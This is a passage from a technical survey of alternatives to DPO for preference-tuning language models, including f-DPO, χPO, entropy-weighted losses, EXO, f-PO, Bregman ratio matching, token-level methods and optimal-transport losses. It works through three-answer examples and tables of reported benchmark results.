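Under forward KL, an answer's reward is −β/u plus a constant, where u is the answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Ignoring the constant, the reward is −β at u = 1 and never rises above zero, so making the preferred answer more probable adds at most β to the reward gap, and the rest must come from making the rejected answer less probable. If labellers prefer an answer 75% of the time, the gap should be 1.1, which at β = 0.1 requires 1/u⁻ − 1/u⁺ = 11, where u⁺ and u⁻ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected answers. The rejected answer must therefore fall below a tenth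 of its original probability, however much the preferred one gains. At the same β, DPO requires u⁺/u⁻ to be about 59,000, which can come from changing either answer's probability.

Jensen-Shannon also has a ceiling, β log 2 above the starting value. Wang and colleagues also use α-divergences, a family that runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. The ceiling for these is β/α.

The penalty also changes where training should end up. Solving for the best policy in the three-answer example at β = 0.1 gives

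| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.38 | 0.62 | almost 0 |
| Forward KL | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.18 | 0.82 | almost 0 |

The forward KL penalty keeps some probability on C, the answer that most labellers reject, but does not share probability more evenly between the two good answers. This fits the finding of GX-Chen and colleagues that a forward KL penalty need not cover all the good answers. The Jensen-Shannon result is mostly due to the scale of the penalty. Near u = 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence has half the curvature of either KL, so the same β gives a weaker penalty. At β = 0.2, its best policy is about 0.35, 0.65 and almost 0, close to the reverse KL result. Comparing penalties at a single β therefore mixes differences in shape with differences in strength.

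### What f-DPO gained in practice

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the open language model Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. For each test prompt they sampled 25 answers at temperature 1, the setting that leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Accuracy is apparently the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly, and guessing would score 50%. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the answers share, so a lower value means more variety. Distinct-2 is the proportion of two-word sequences that are not repeats.

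| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Replacing reverse KL with forward KL lowers DPO's accuracy by 12.9 points, three quarters of its lead over guessing. The outputs become more varied, with entropy up 6%, self-BLEU down 5%, and distinct-2 up 39% from a very low base. This added variety isn't worth the lost accuracy, especially as sampling settings can change the same metrics without retraining. Raising the temperature to 1.4 lowered the DPO model's self-BLEU from 0.880 to 0.798 and raised its distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657, although some of that variety may be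 incoherent text.

The small differences in the table deserve little weight. Accuracy is higher at α = 0.5 than at α = 0.3, which breaks the expected order and suggests noise of a couple of points. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 should make answers more alike, but the DPO model's Self-BLEU improved slightly, to 0.867.

Jensen-Shannon looks like the most useful alternative, since it loses almost no accuracy. When GPT-4 compared answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, it favoured the Jensen-Shannon model over the reverse KL model, even though the reverse KL model was more accurate on HH. But the Jensen-Shannon model's answers were barely more varied than DPO's, so the comparison is evidence about quality more than diversity.

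f-DPO has a clearer advantage over reinforcement learning with the same penalties. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, became unstable when Wang and colleagues subtracted a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty from each answer's reward, because those penalties fluctuate so much that the algorithm struggles to predict future reward. They had to optimise the penalty separately. On a film-review task with GPT-2-large, f-DPO still reached higher reward than PPO for the same divergence from the reference model, even though PPO had access to the true reward.

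In at least one later test, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH with f-DPO at seven values of α from 0 to 1. They stopped at 1 because answers became incoherent beyond it. They plot the results as a baseline for their own method, rather than reporting figures as Wang and colleagues do.

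### Chi-squared and over-optimisation

The chi-squared divergence fails f-DPO's condition, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses it to counter over-optimisation when preference data are limited. In over-optimisation, a policy's true quality falls while its estimated reward keeps rising. This happens when the policy moves towards answers that the preference data barely cover, where the reward estimate may be badly wrong.

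Suppose that the estimate has a root-mean-square error of ε on answers from the reference model. The tuned policy's answers come from a different distribution, and its average error can be larger. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much larger:

average error under π ≤ ε × √C(π), where C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

The coverage coefficient C(π) equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference model. In the three-answer example, the target at β = 1 has a coefficient of 1.09, while a policy that always gives B has a coefficient of 3.3. A policy that always gives an answer with reference probability 0.001 has a coefficient of 1,000 but a KL divergence of only 6.9. A chi-squared penalty therefore limits the growth of errors in the reward much more strongly than a KL penalty does.

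Huang and colleagues add KL to the chi-squared penalty so that it can be used in a DPO-style loss. The combined penalty has f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u and f′(u) = u + log u. The logarithm makes the slope go to minus infinity as u approaches zero, which restores the reward formula, and the u term provides the stronger penalty on answers that become much more probable. Their method, χPO, is DPO with u + log u in place of log u, plus a cap on the size of the reward gap. The KL term can have any positive weight up to that of the chi-squared term without weakening the guarantee.

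For the ratios 2 and 0.5, the gap is 2.89, and for 20 and 0.5 it is 23.2. A large increase in the preferred answer's probability therefore accounts for any plausible reward difference, and increasing it further does little to lower the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability by at most roughly 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for KL. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 11 and 22,000.

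Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has one common answer and two rare ones. In a version with ten preference pairs, the reference model gives the common answer 50% of the time, each rare answer 5% of the time, and a fourth answer the remaining 40%. The true reward is 0.5 for the common answer, 1 for one rare answer, and 0 for the other rare answer and the fourth. If neither rare answer appears in the data, the data don't show which is better, and the fit may favor the worthless one. When that happens at β = 0.1, DPO's policy gives the worthless rare answer 94% of the time and gets an average true reward of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. The χPO policy gives it 26% of the time and gets 0.36.

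The general guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With n preference pairs and a suitable β, the shortfall in true expected reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C(π*) log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where V bounds the reward gaps that candidate policies can imply and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Four times as many pairs halve the bound. Only the coverage of the comparison policy appears in it. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, and Huang and colleagues construct a case in which no value of β rescues DPO.

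The coverage assumption is therefore weak in that the data need not cover every policy. But the guarantee is useful only if some good policy stays close to what the reference model writes, which is a demanding condition for long answers. If tokens were independent and each contributed a coverage coefficient of 1.05, the coefficient would be about 130 for a 100-token answer and about 17,000 for a 200-token answer.

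The theorem also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both answers in each pair come from the reference model, and that the network can represent the optimal policy exactly. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind without the Bradley-Terry assumption. The best β depends on coverage, which nobody knows in advance.

They tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia 1B. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the win rates are averages over three runs:

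| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapses at the smaller β and χPO does not, as the theory predicts. However, χPO always has a stronger penalty at a given β, because it adds a chi-squared term to DPO's KL penalty. With each method at its best setting, the difference is 0.7 points, well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. In practice, χPO reduces the damage from a badly chosen β or too much training. Win rates do not show whether it also keeps answers more varied.

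### Splitting KL into entropy and cross-entropy

It is also possible to keep KL and change the balance between its two parts:

KL(π‖π₀) = −H(π) + H(π, π₀).

The entropy H(π) = −Σ π log π is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy H(π, π₀) = −Σ π log π₀ is high when the policy gives answers that are improbable under the reference model. The KL penalty thus rewards variety and punishes unfamiliar answers in equal measure. Giving the entropy T times the weight of the cross-entropy changes the objective to

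maximise E[r(x, y)] + Tβ H(π) − β H(π, π₀).

The best policy is proportional to π₀^(1/T) exp(r/(Tβ)), which is the usual target distribution raised to the power 1/T and renormalised. The corresponding pairwise loss differs from DPO's in a single coefficient:

−log σ(Tβ log[π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)] − β log[π₀(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]).

At T = 1 this is DPO. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the DPO target is (0.55, 0.37, 0.08). Setting T = 0.5 sharpens it to (0.68, 0.30, 0.02), and T = 2 flattens it to (0.46, 0.37, 0.17). When Tβ = 1, the policy is proportional to the labellers' implied preferences times the reference model's probabilities raised to a power. At β = 0.1 and T = 10, the policy is (0.42, 0.44, 0.14), close to the implied preferences of (0.40, 0.45, 0.15).

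Two papers arrived at this loss with opposite aims. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* calls the method H-DPO and sets T below 1, on the grounds that reverse KL does not always seek a single mode strongly enough. Slocum and colleagues call it Soft Preference Learning and set T above 1, to counter the loss of variety that they attribute to the KL penalty. (H-DPO's own symbol for T is α. In Soft Preference Learning, T is the ratio α/β.)

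The H-DPO experiments started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B and used three random seeds. The tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming), MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) and IFEval (following instructions).

| T | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 | 0.326 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 | 0.339 |
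| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 | 0.364 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 | 0.391 |

Slight sharpening improves scores on every task, by between half a point and 2.4 points. The GSM8K gain is about as large as the variation between seeds, but the HumanEval gain at T = 0.95 is much larger than that variation. Answers become steadily less varied as T falls and more varied as it rises, with an entropy of 1.72 and a self-BLEU of 0.252 at T = 1.2. The paper's claim that H-DPO produces more diverse answers at equal performance therefore depends on raising the sampling temperature after training. On MMLU-Pro, the sharpened models' scores held up better at higher sampling temperatures, and their answers had more entropy than DPO's at the same score.

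T resembles a sampling temperature, but it acts on whole answers, whereas an ordinary temperature acts on each token separately. Suppose the first word of an answer is X with probability 0.3 or Y with probability 0.7. X is always followed by the same ending, and Y by either of two equally likely endings, so the three complete answers have probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. A token temperature of 2 changes these to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, making the least likely answer the most likely. Setting T = 2 instead gives 0.32, 0.34 and 0.34, which preserves the order. A high token temperature also makes nonsense words more likely at each token, so an answer of hundreds of tokens has hundreds of chances to include one.

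Slocum and colleagues compared the two kinds of temperature on HH, using Mistral-7B-Instruct with β = 0.1 and T from 1 to 11. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a token temperature in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. When the comparison also included sampling rules that discard improbable tokens, such as min-p, which drops any token much less likely than the top one, Soft Preference Learning beat every sampling method in six of the nine. Quality still declined at high T, but the answers did not become mostly nonsense.

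They also tested mathematics with up to 128 attempts per problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Variety should help most here, because repeating a wrong solution is useless. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Method | GSM8K hard, 1 attempt | GSM8K hard, 128 | GSM8K medium, 1 attempt | GSM8K medium, 128 | MATH hard, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.4 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 85.3 | 28.0 |
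| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 6.1 | 80.2 | 30.6 |
| Soft Preference Learning, T = 1.1 | 1.2 | 58.3 | 5.8 | 81.1 | 29.2 |
| Soft Preference Learning, T = 1.2 | 0.9 | 43.1 | 5.2 | 74.4 | 31.9 |

On hard GSM8K problems, T = 1.1 solves about ten points more than DPO after 128 attempts, but T = 1.2 solves nearly six points fewer, so the result is sensitive to T. DPO is better on medium problems throughout. On easy GSM8K problems, it solves 34.2% at the first attempt, against 24.3% for T = 1.1. The comparison used 200 problems from each dataset, so the four-point lead over a token temperature of 1.1 on hard problems is at most eight problems. That lead also depends on the sampling rule. With min-p sampling, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems, and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions.

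The two papers' results are consistent on programming but conflict on GSM8K. H-DPO's best single-answer scores came from T slightly below 1, but T = 1.1 did better on HumanEval once the number of attempts passed 100. On GSM8K, H-DPO did best at T = 0.8 even with many attempts. The conflict may arise because H-DPO's result averages over problems of all difficulties, while Soft Preference Learning's gain is confined to the hard ones. The papers also used different values of β. H-DPO kept the settings of an existing recipe, which according to Slocum and colleagues uses β = 0.01, while they raised it to 0.1 because that substantially improved problem-solving.

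## What changes when the policy is fitted to its target with a different divergence?

Other methods keep the KL penalty, and therefore the target π₀ exp(r/β)/Z, but fit the policy to that target with a different divergence. EXO (efficient exact optimization), from Ji and colleagues, uses reverse KL, and f-PO, from Han and colleagues, allows any f-divergence. When each prompt has several scored answers, both methods compare distributions. On ordinary preference pairs, they only change the loss function applied to DPO's margin, and most of the new losses move the optimum away from the target.

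### Comparing distributions over a few sampled answers

EXO and f-PO use the same set-up as the generalised DPO loss, in which the reference model writes K answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The scores give one probability distribution over the K answers, and the policy's log-ratios give another:

q_k = exp(r_k/β_r) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β_r)

p_k = exp(β_π × log-ratio_k) / Σ_j exp(β_π × log-ratio_j)

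Both formulas are softmaxes, which exponentiate each number and divide by the sum. Z cancels in the division, and π₀ does not appear in q because sampling from the reference model already accounts for it. The loss is a divergence between p and q.

The product of the two constants is the usual β. Ji and colleagues prove that every split with the same product has the same optimal policy. They tested four splits of β = 0.05 on dialogue, and GPT-4 chose the tuned model's answer over the starting model's between 76.5% and 83.5% of the time, depending on the split. With 100 test prompts, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

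Take the three-answer example with both constants at 1, and suppose that the reference model happens to write A, B and C once each. Training has not started, so every log-ratio is zero and p is uniform. The last two rows show how strongly a gradient step pushes each answer's log-ratio up or down:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of rewards, q | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Softmax of log-ratios, p | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
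| Step under forward KL | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.18 |
| Step under reverse KL | +0.10 | +0.13 | −0.23 |

The forward KL step is q − p. The reverse KL step, which EXO uses, is initially (reward − 0.7)/3 for each response, where 0.7 is the average reward. This is the same update that reinforcement learning would make with the average reward as its baseline. Both steps reach zero when the policy p equals the target q, which is 0.55, 0.37, 0.08 at β = 1.

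The two divergences differ sharply once the policy gives a good answer very little probability. Suppose that p has become 0.84, 0.01, 0.15. Forward KL pushes B up with a strength of 0.44, but reverse KL only with 0.04, because its step for each answer is multiplied by that answer's current probability. In practice, this is why reverse KL is mode-seeking and does little to recover an answer that the policy has nearly dropped.

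### What a larger K changes

A draw of three answers from the reference model contains all of A, B and C only 18% of the time. C is missing from 51% of draws, and in 16% all three answers are the same, so the step is zero. If the rewards are exact, a small K still does not move the optimum, because the target makes p equal to q in every possible draw and so has zero loss whether K is 2 or 1,000.

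The choice of K matters when the policy has not reached the target or cannot reach it. At the start of training, the reverse KL between the two softmaxes, averaged over draws, is 0.042 for K = 2 and 0.053 for K = 3, while the reverse KL between the full distributions is 0.070. As K grows, the sampled loss converges to the full divergence, for the same reason as in the generalised DPO loss. Ji and colleagues prove that, in this limit, EXO's gradient points in the same direction as that of the RLHF objective, whatever the policy's architecture. Han and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for every f-divergence. They call their loss an unbiased way to optimise the divergence, but this is true only in the limit.

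The evidence on finite K comes from a small task in which GPT-2-large completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. EXO's trade-off between reward and KL from the reference model improved with K and had begun to level off by K = 8. The forward KL version's trade-off improved from ordinary pairs to K = 4, then got worse at K = 8. Ji and colleagues attribute the decline to forward KL spreading probability between the target's modes. They also sampled 256 completions for each of several prompts and compared the tuned models' probabilities with the target's. DPO gave too much probability to completions that the reference model rarely generates, while EXO was close to the target on the common ones. This comparison fits the explanation, but the models had been trained on pairs, where other differences between the two losses also affect the results.

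### One labelled pair

Ordinary preference pairs have K = 2 and no rewards. The policy's softmax then reduces to σ(m) for the preferred answer and σ(−m) for the rejected one, where m is β × margin. Since the reward softmax is unknown, both methods replace it with the label, slightly softened to avoid infinities: 1 − ε for the preferred answer and ε for the rejected one, with ε = 0.001. The f-PO loss becomes

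(1 − ε) f(σ(m)/(1 − ε)) + ε f(σ(−m)/ε).

The loss depends on the policy only through m, as in DPO. With f(u) = −log u and ε going to zero, the loss is −log σ(m), which is the DPO loss. With f(u) = u log u, it is the EXO loss. Any other f gives a different function of m. No choice of f adds information about answers outside the pair, so distribution matching in this setting only means choosing how the loss varies with m.

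Han and colleagues mostly use the α-divergence, with

f(u) = [u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α] / [α(α − 1)],

which approaches EXO's reverse KL as α goes to 0 and DPO's forward KL as α goes to 1. (In f-DPO, where α describes the penalty, DPO is at α = 0.) The slope of each curve determines how hard a pair pushes the policy to widen its margin. For DPO the push is σ(−m), and for EXO it is σ(m)σ(−m) × (6.9 − m), where 6.9 is log((1 − ε)/ε). For the α-divergence it is

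σ(m)σ(−m)/α × [((1 − ε)/σ(m))^α − (ε/σ(−m))^α].

| β × margin | DPO | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | EXO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Optimum if 75% of labellers agree | 1.10 | 2.04 | 3.35 | 3.45 |

DPO's gradient is largest on pairs that the policy has badly wrong, while EXO's is largest on pairs that the policy cannot yet separate and much smaller on those it confidently orders against the label. EXO's weighting could help with noisy labels, since the labeller is sometimes wrong when the policy confidently disagrees. The shape of each curve matters more than its overall height because the experiments in both papers use the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients.

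The last row shows a less welcome difference. Suppose that a fraction p of labellers choose the first answer. The average loss is lowest where the pushes from the two kinds of label balance:

p × push(m) = (1 − p) × push(−m).

A loss keeps the Bradley-Terry target only if this balance occurs at p = σ(m), where p/(1 − p) = eᵐ. The push at −m must therefore be eᵐ times the push at m. For m = 2, that factor is 7.4. DPO's two entries, 0.88 and 0.12, have this ratio, but EXO's, 0.94 and 0.52, have a ratio of only 1.8.

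EXO's optimum on hard labels is m = 6.9 × (2p − 1). This is linear in p, like the optimum of IPO, the squared-loss method, but 13.8 times as large. With 75% agreement, the fitted policy predicts 97% agreement. In the three-answer example at β = 1, with all pairs equally common, EXO ends at 0.54, 0.45, 0.01 when the target is 0.55, 0.37, 0.08, so the answer that most labellers reject nearly vanishes. The shift comes from applying reverse KL to individual labels when the theory requires the true preference rate. Smoothing doesn't cause it, since DPO with the same ε would still end up almost exactly at the target.

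Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to f-PO on pairs in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. Their example is the Jeffrey divergence, the sum of the two KLs, without smoothing. Their formula for its optimum is wrong, but a direct calculation supports their conclusion. Where 75% of labellers agree, the loss is lowest at a predicted rate of about 65%. f-PO can therefore sharpen or flatten the result, depending on f.

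### What the sweep over α measured

Han and colleagues tuned Pythia 2.8B on the helpfulness part of HH with different values of α. The win rate changed smoothly with α, approached the results for the two KL divergences at either end of the range, and was highest at α = 0.1. At that setting, GPT-4 preferred the tuned model to the starting model 80.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for DPO, a figure they took from Ji and colleagues.

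This result doesn't by itself show that mode-seeking works better than mode-covering, because α also changes where training ends up. When 75% of labellers agree, the curve for α = 0.1 has its optimum about three times as far out as DPO's at the same β, so part of the sweep may amount to lowering β. The runs used β_π = 0.5, a strong penalty for dialogue, where Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1. A fairer test would tune β separately for each α.

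A later comparison supports this reading. Kim and colleagues trained one starting model with DPO and several f-PO curves at β = 0.1, and α = 0.1 led DPO by 4 points, down from 22.5 in the earlier experiment. Its answers also had lower entropy than DPO's (2.30 against 2.80), as expected if its optimum is sharper. The two experiments used somewhat different data and optimisers, so β may not explain all of the change.

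The setting α = 0.1 also did not carry over to larger models. For their main benchmarks, Han and colleagues used values between 0.925 and 0.99, together with a margin from SimPO, a DPO variant that averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens and drops the reference model. At α = 0.99, the push differs from DPO's by little more than 1% for m between −2 and 2, so the choice of divergence can explain very little of any gain at that setting.

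### Changing the curve without moving the target

Kim and colleagues looked for losses that keep DPO's optimum by construction. Their method, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), trains the policy to estimate the ratio of reversed to observed labels. If a fraction p of labellers prefer the first answer, the true ratio is (1 − p)/p. The policy's estimate is R = e⁻ᵐ, which equals the true ratio for every pair exactly when the policy is the target.

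To measure the error, choose a strictly convex function h. The Bregman divergence between the true ratio a and the estimate R is

h(a) − h(R) − h′(R)(a − R),

the gap at a between the curve of h and its tangent at R. It is zero only when the two are equal. The true ratio is unknown, but apart from a constant it enters only through the product a × h′(R). Observed labels occur at rate p, and p × (1 − p)/p = 1 − p is simply the rate of the opposite label. Swapping the two answers in each training pair, which turns R into 1/R, therefore gives the missing average. The resulting loss needs no reward model and no Z:

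h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

DPO is the case h(R) = [R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)]/2, for which the loss reduces to log(1 + R). The main new family, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), has a parameter λ and a push of (e^(−(1+λ)m) + e^(λm))/4. Dividing by 4 makes its push equal to DPO's at the start of training.

| β × margin | DPO | SBA, λ = −0.5 | SBA, λ = 0 | SBA, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 2.10 | 13.68 |
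| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 13.65 |

Every column passes the balance test, since the entry at −2 is 7.4 times the entry at 2. At λ = −0.5 the loss is e^(−m/2), the exponential loss used by the classification algorithm AdaBoost. Minimizing any of these losses reaches the target if the preference rates are accurate, but the larger values of λ look risky with only one label per pair. At λ = 0 the push to widen the margin never fades to zero, and at λ = 1 it grows as the margin widens. In both cases the loss on a single label has no lower bound.

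Kim and colleagues had to limit this growth because gradients became large when R was very small. They clipped R at 0.01 on HH, which corresponds to m = 4.6. In the usual implementation, a clipped pair contributes no gradient. The clip therefore gives SBA a finite stopping point that DPO lacks, which may partly explain why SBA did better than DPO on both win rate and diversity. Testing DPO with the same clip would help settle this.

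BPO can also be combined with a different penalty by replacing the logistic loss in f-DPO with one based on h. The penalty then determines the target, and h determines how much each pair counts during training. With forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties, switching from the logistic loss to SBA improved nine of ten measurements of quality and diversity.

Not every method that estimates a ratio has DPO's target. Kim and colleagues contrast BPO with direct density ratio optimization, a 2025 method that uses separate collections of preferred and rejected answers. It fits the policy to the distribution of preferred answers. In the three-answer example, if the reference model writes both answers in each pair, that distribution is 0.54, 0.34, 0.12. This target has no β, so it has no setting that makes the policy sharper or keeps it closer to the reference model.

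### Matching ratios token by token

All the losses so far score whole answers. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies ratio matching to single tokens. Its method, TBPO, uses the same preference pairs but assumes that the label holds at every position. For example, the preferred answer's tenth token, given its first nine, counts as better than the rejected answer's tenth token, given its own first nine.

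The score of a token can be its value Q, the expected reward if the model writes that token and the reference model writes the rest. Under the method's token-level objective,

Q = β log(π(token|prefix)/π₀(token|prefix)) + β log Z(prefix),

where the prefix is the prompt plus the answer so far. In DPO the Z terms cancel because both answers share a prompt. Here the two tokens follow different prefixes, so a factor Z(rejected prefix)/Z(preferred prefix) stays in the ratio. It corrects for the possibility that one answer was already in a better position before the current token. TBPO-Q estimates log Z with a small extra network on top of the language model, and blocks that network's gradients from reaching the model itself. TBPO-A scores tokens by their advantage, meaning Q minus its average at that prefix, which leaves a difference between two KL divergences in place of the Z terms.

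Nguyen and colleagues prove that the loss recovers the optimal token-level policy, and report better alignment and more varied output than with several sequence-level and token-level methods. This optimum differs from DPO's because Q is calculated as if the reference model will finish the answer, although the tuned policy will do so. Suppose that A and C begin with the same word and B with another. At β = 0.1, the shared first word has a value of only 0.71, because the reference model would go on to write C two times in seven. The token-level optimum then gives A and B probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. The usual target gives them 0.38 and 0.62, since a tuned policy that starts A's first word will almost never continue to C. At β = 1 the gap is small, with probabilities for A, B and C of 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08 at the token-level optimum and 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08 under the usual target.

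The assumption about labels is also strong. Someone who prefers an answer overall has not judged its tenth token, and the tenth tokens of two answers may be unrelated. Applying the overall label to each token treats mistakes in the preferred answer as good and correct steps in the rejected answer as bad. Averaging over many pairs can remove some of this noise, but the theorem assumes token-level preferences and does not show that whole-answer labels produce them.

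### The cost of closer matching

Comparing distributions over several answers avoids the problem with hard labels, because the reward softmax is graded. But it brings back much of the work DPO was designed to remove, including training a reward model, sampling K answers to every prompt and scoring them. Each training step must also compute the policy's probability for all K answers. Ji and colleagues used K = 4 for their larger tasks. The samples come from the fixed reference model, so they can be generated once, which still takes less compute than RLHF's fresh sampling throughout training.

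Errors in the reward model pass directly into the target. Ji and colleagues still saw over-optimisation, and warn that the reward model's accuracy matters more for a mode-seeking method, which concentrates on whatever the reward model ranks highest. Moving from labelled pairs to four scored answers helped with either divergence. On summarisation, it raised the win rate over the starting model from 57% to 70% for the DPO-style loss, and from 83% to 88.5% for EXO.

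Sampling noise is harder to remove. The large-K theorems rely on the average of π/π₀ over the sample being close to 1. Its standard deviation is √((C(π) − 1)/K), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient from the analysis of χPO. If C(π) is 130, the earlier illustrative value for a 100-token answer, the standard deviation at K = 4 is 5.7. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 13,000 answers per prompt. We can therefore conclude little about long answers from the exact correspondence with RLHF once the policy has moved well away from the reference model. Drawing new samples from the current policy would reduce the noise, but these methods were designed to avoid such on-policy sampling.

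## What do Wasserstein and optimal transport losses compare?

An optimal transport problem needs two distributions and a cost function for moving probability between them. Preference-tuning methods that use optimal transport differ in both. The best-known one, alignment via optimal transport (AOT), compares two collections of scores. Others compare next-token probabilities, the tokens of two answers, or two preference datasets. Several methods keep DPO's logistic loss and use transport only to decide which scores to compare or how much weight to give each token.

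### Dominance by sorting

AOT, by Melnyk and colleagues, scores each answer by its log-ratio and aims to make the preferred scores stochastically dominate the rejected ones. This means the lowest preferred score should be at least as high as the lowest rejected score, the median preferred score at least as high as the median rejected score, and so on.

Write Q⁺(t) and Q⁻(t) for the quantiles of the preferred and the rejected scores. AOT minimises

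∫₀¹ h(Q⁺(t) − Q⁻(t)) dt,

where h is a convex cost that is high for negative differences. The usual choice is the logistic cost h(d) = −log σ(βd), the same curve as in DPO. Because h is convex, this integral is the lowest possible cost of transporting one set of scores onto the other, when matching a preferred score u with a rejected score v costs h(u − v), and sorting finds the cheapest plan. A training step therefore computes the log-ratios in a batch, sorts the two lists, matches them by rank and follows the gradient with the matching held fixed.

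Take a batch of three prompts at β = 1. The preferred scores are 2, 0 and −1, and the rejected scores are 1, −2 and 0.5. As paired in the data, the differences are 1, 2 and −1.5. Sorting gives −1, 0, 2 and −2, 0.5, 1, with differences of 1, −0.5 and 1. The last three columns show how strongly a gradient step pushes preferred scores up and rejected scores down:

| Prompt | Preferred score | Rejected score | DPO, both answers | AOT, preferred | AOT, rejected |
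|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

DPO concentrates on prompt 3, the only pair where the preferred answer ranks below the rejected one. AOT pushes hardest on the preferred answer to prompt 2, which already outranks its rejected answer by the widest margin, and much less on the preferred answer to prompt 3.

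The average loss is 0.714 for DPO and 0.534 for AOT. With the logistic cost, the AOT loss can never exceed the DPO loss on the same batch, because sorting gives the lowest loss of any matching, and the dataset's own pairing is one of those matchings. An AOT loss below the DPO loss therefore doesn't indicate a better policy. If every preferred answer outscores its rival, the preferred scores dominate the rejected ones, but dominance can also hold when some pairs are in the wrong order. For example, preferred scores of 5 and 1 dominate rejected scores of 0 and 4, even though the second preferred answer scores lower than its rival.

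Unlike the unpaired version, the paired version of AOT uses the log-probability gap between the two answers in each pair. It sorts the policy's gaps and the reference model's gaps separately, then trains the policy's sorted gaps to dominate the reference model's. This sorting also loses part of the pairing. Suppose the reference model's gaps on two pairs are 10 and −10, and the policy's are −9 and 11. The sorted differences are 1 and 1, so dominance holds, but the DPO margins, which compare the gaps on the same pair, are −19 and 21.

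At the start of training, both versions have the same gradient as DPO, because every log-ratio is zero and every pair gets the same weight. The gradients diverge as the scores spread out, which happens later when β is small. Melnyk and colleagues used β = 0.01, at which the logistic curve is nearly straight for score differences of a few units. If the curve were exactly straight, the matching wouldn't affect the loss, because every matching has the same average score difference. At this β, sorting matters only once score differences reach the tens, which can happen with long answers.

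### What happens after dominance

AOT moves the preferred and rejected scores apart, although the word "transport" suggests moving one distribution onto the other. The cost function h determines how far apart. With the hinge cost max(0, −d), the integral is the Wasserstein distance from the preferred scores to the nearest collection that dominates the rejected ones, and it reaches zero once the preferred scores dominate. The logistic cost keeps falling as the gaps widen, which Melnyk and colleagues regard as an advantage because quantiles continue to improve after they pass the required level.

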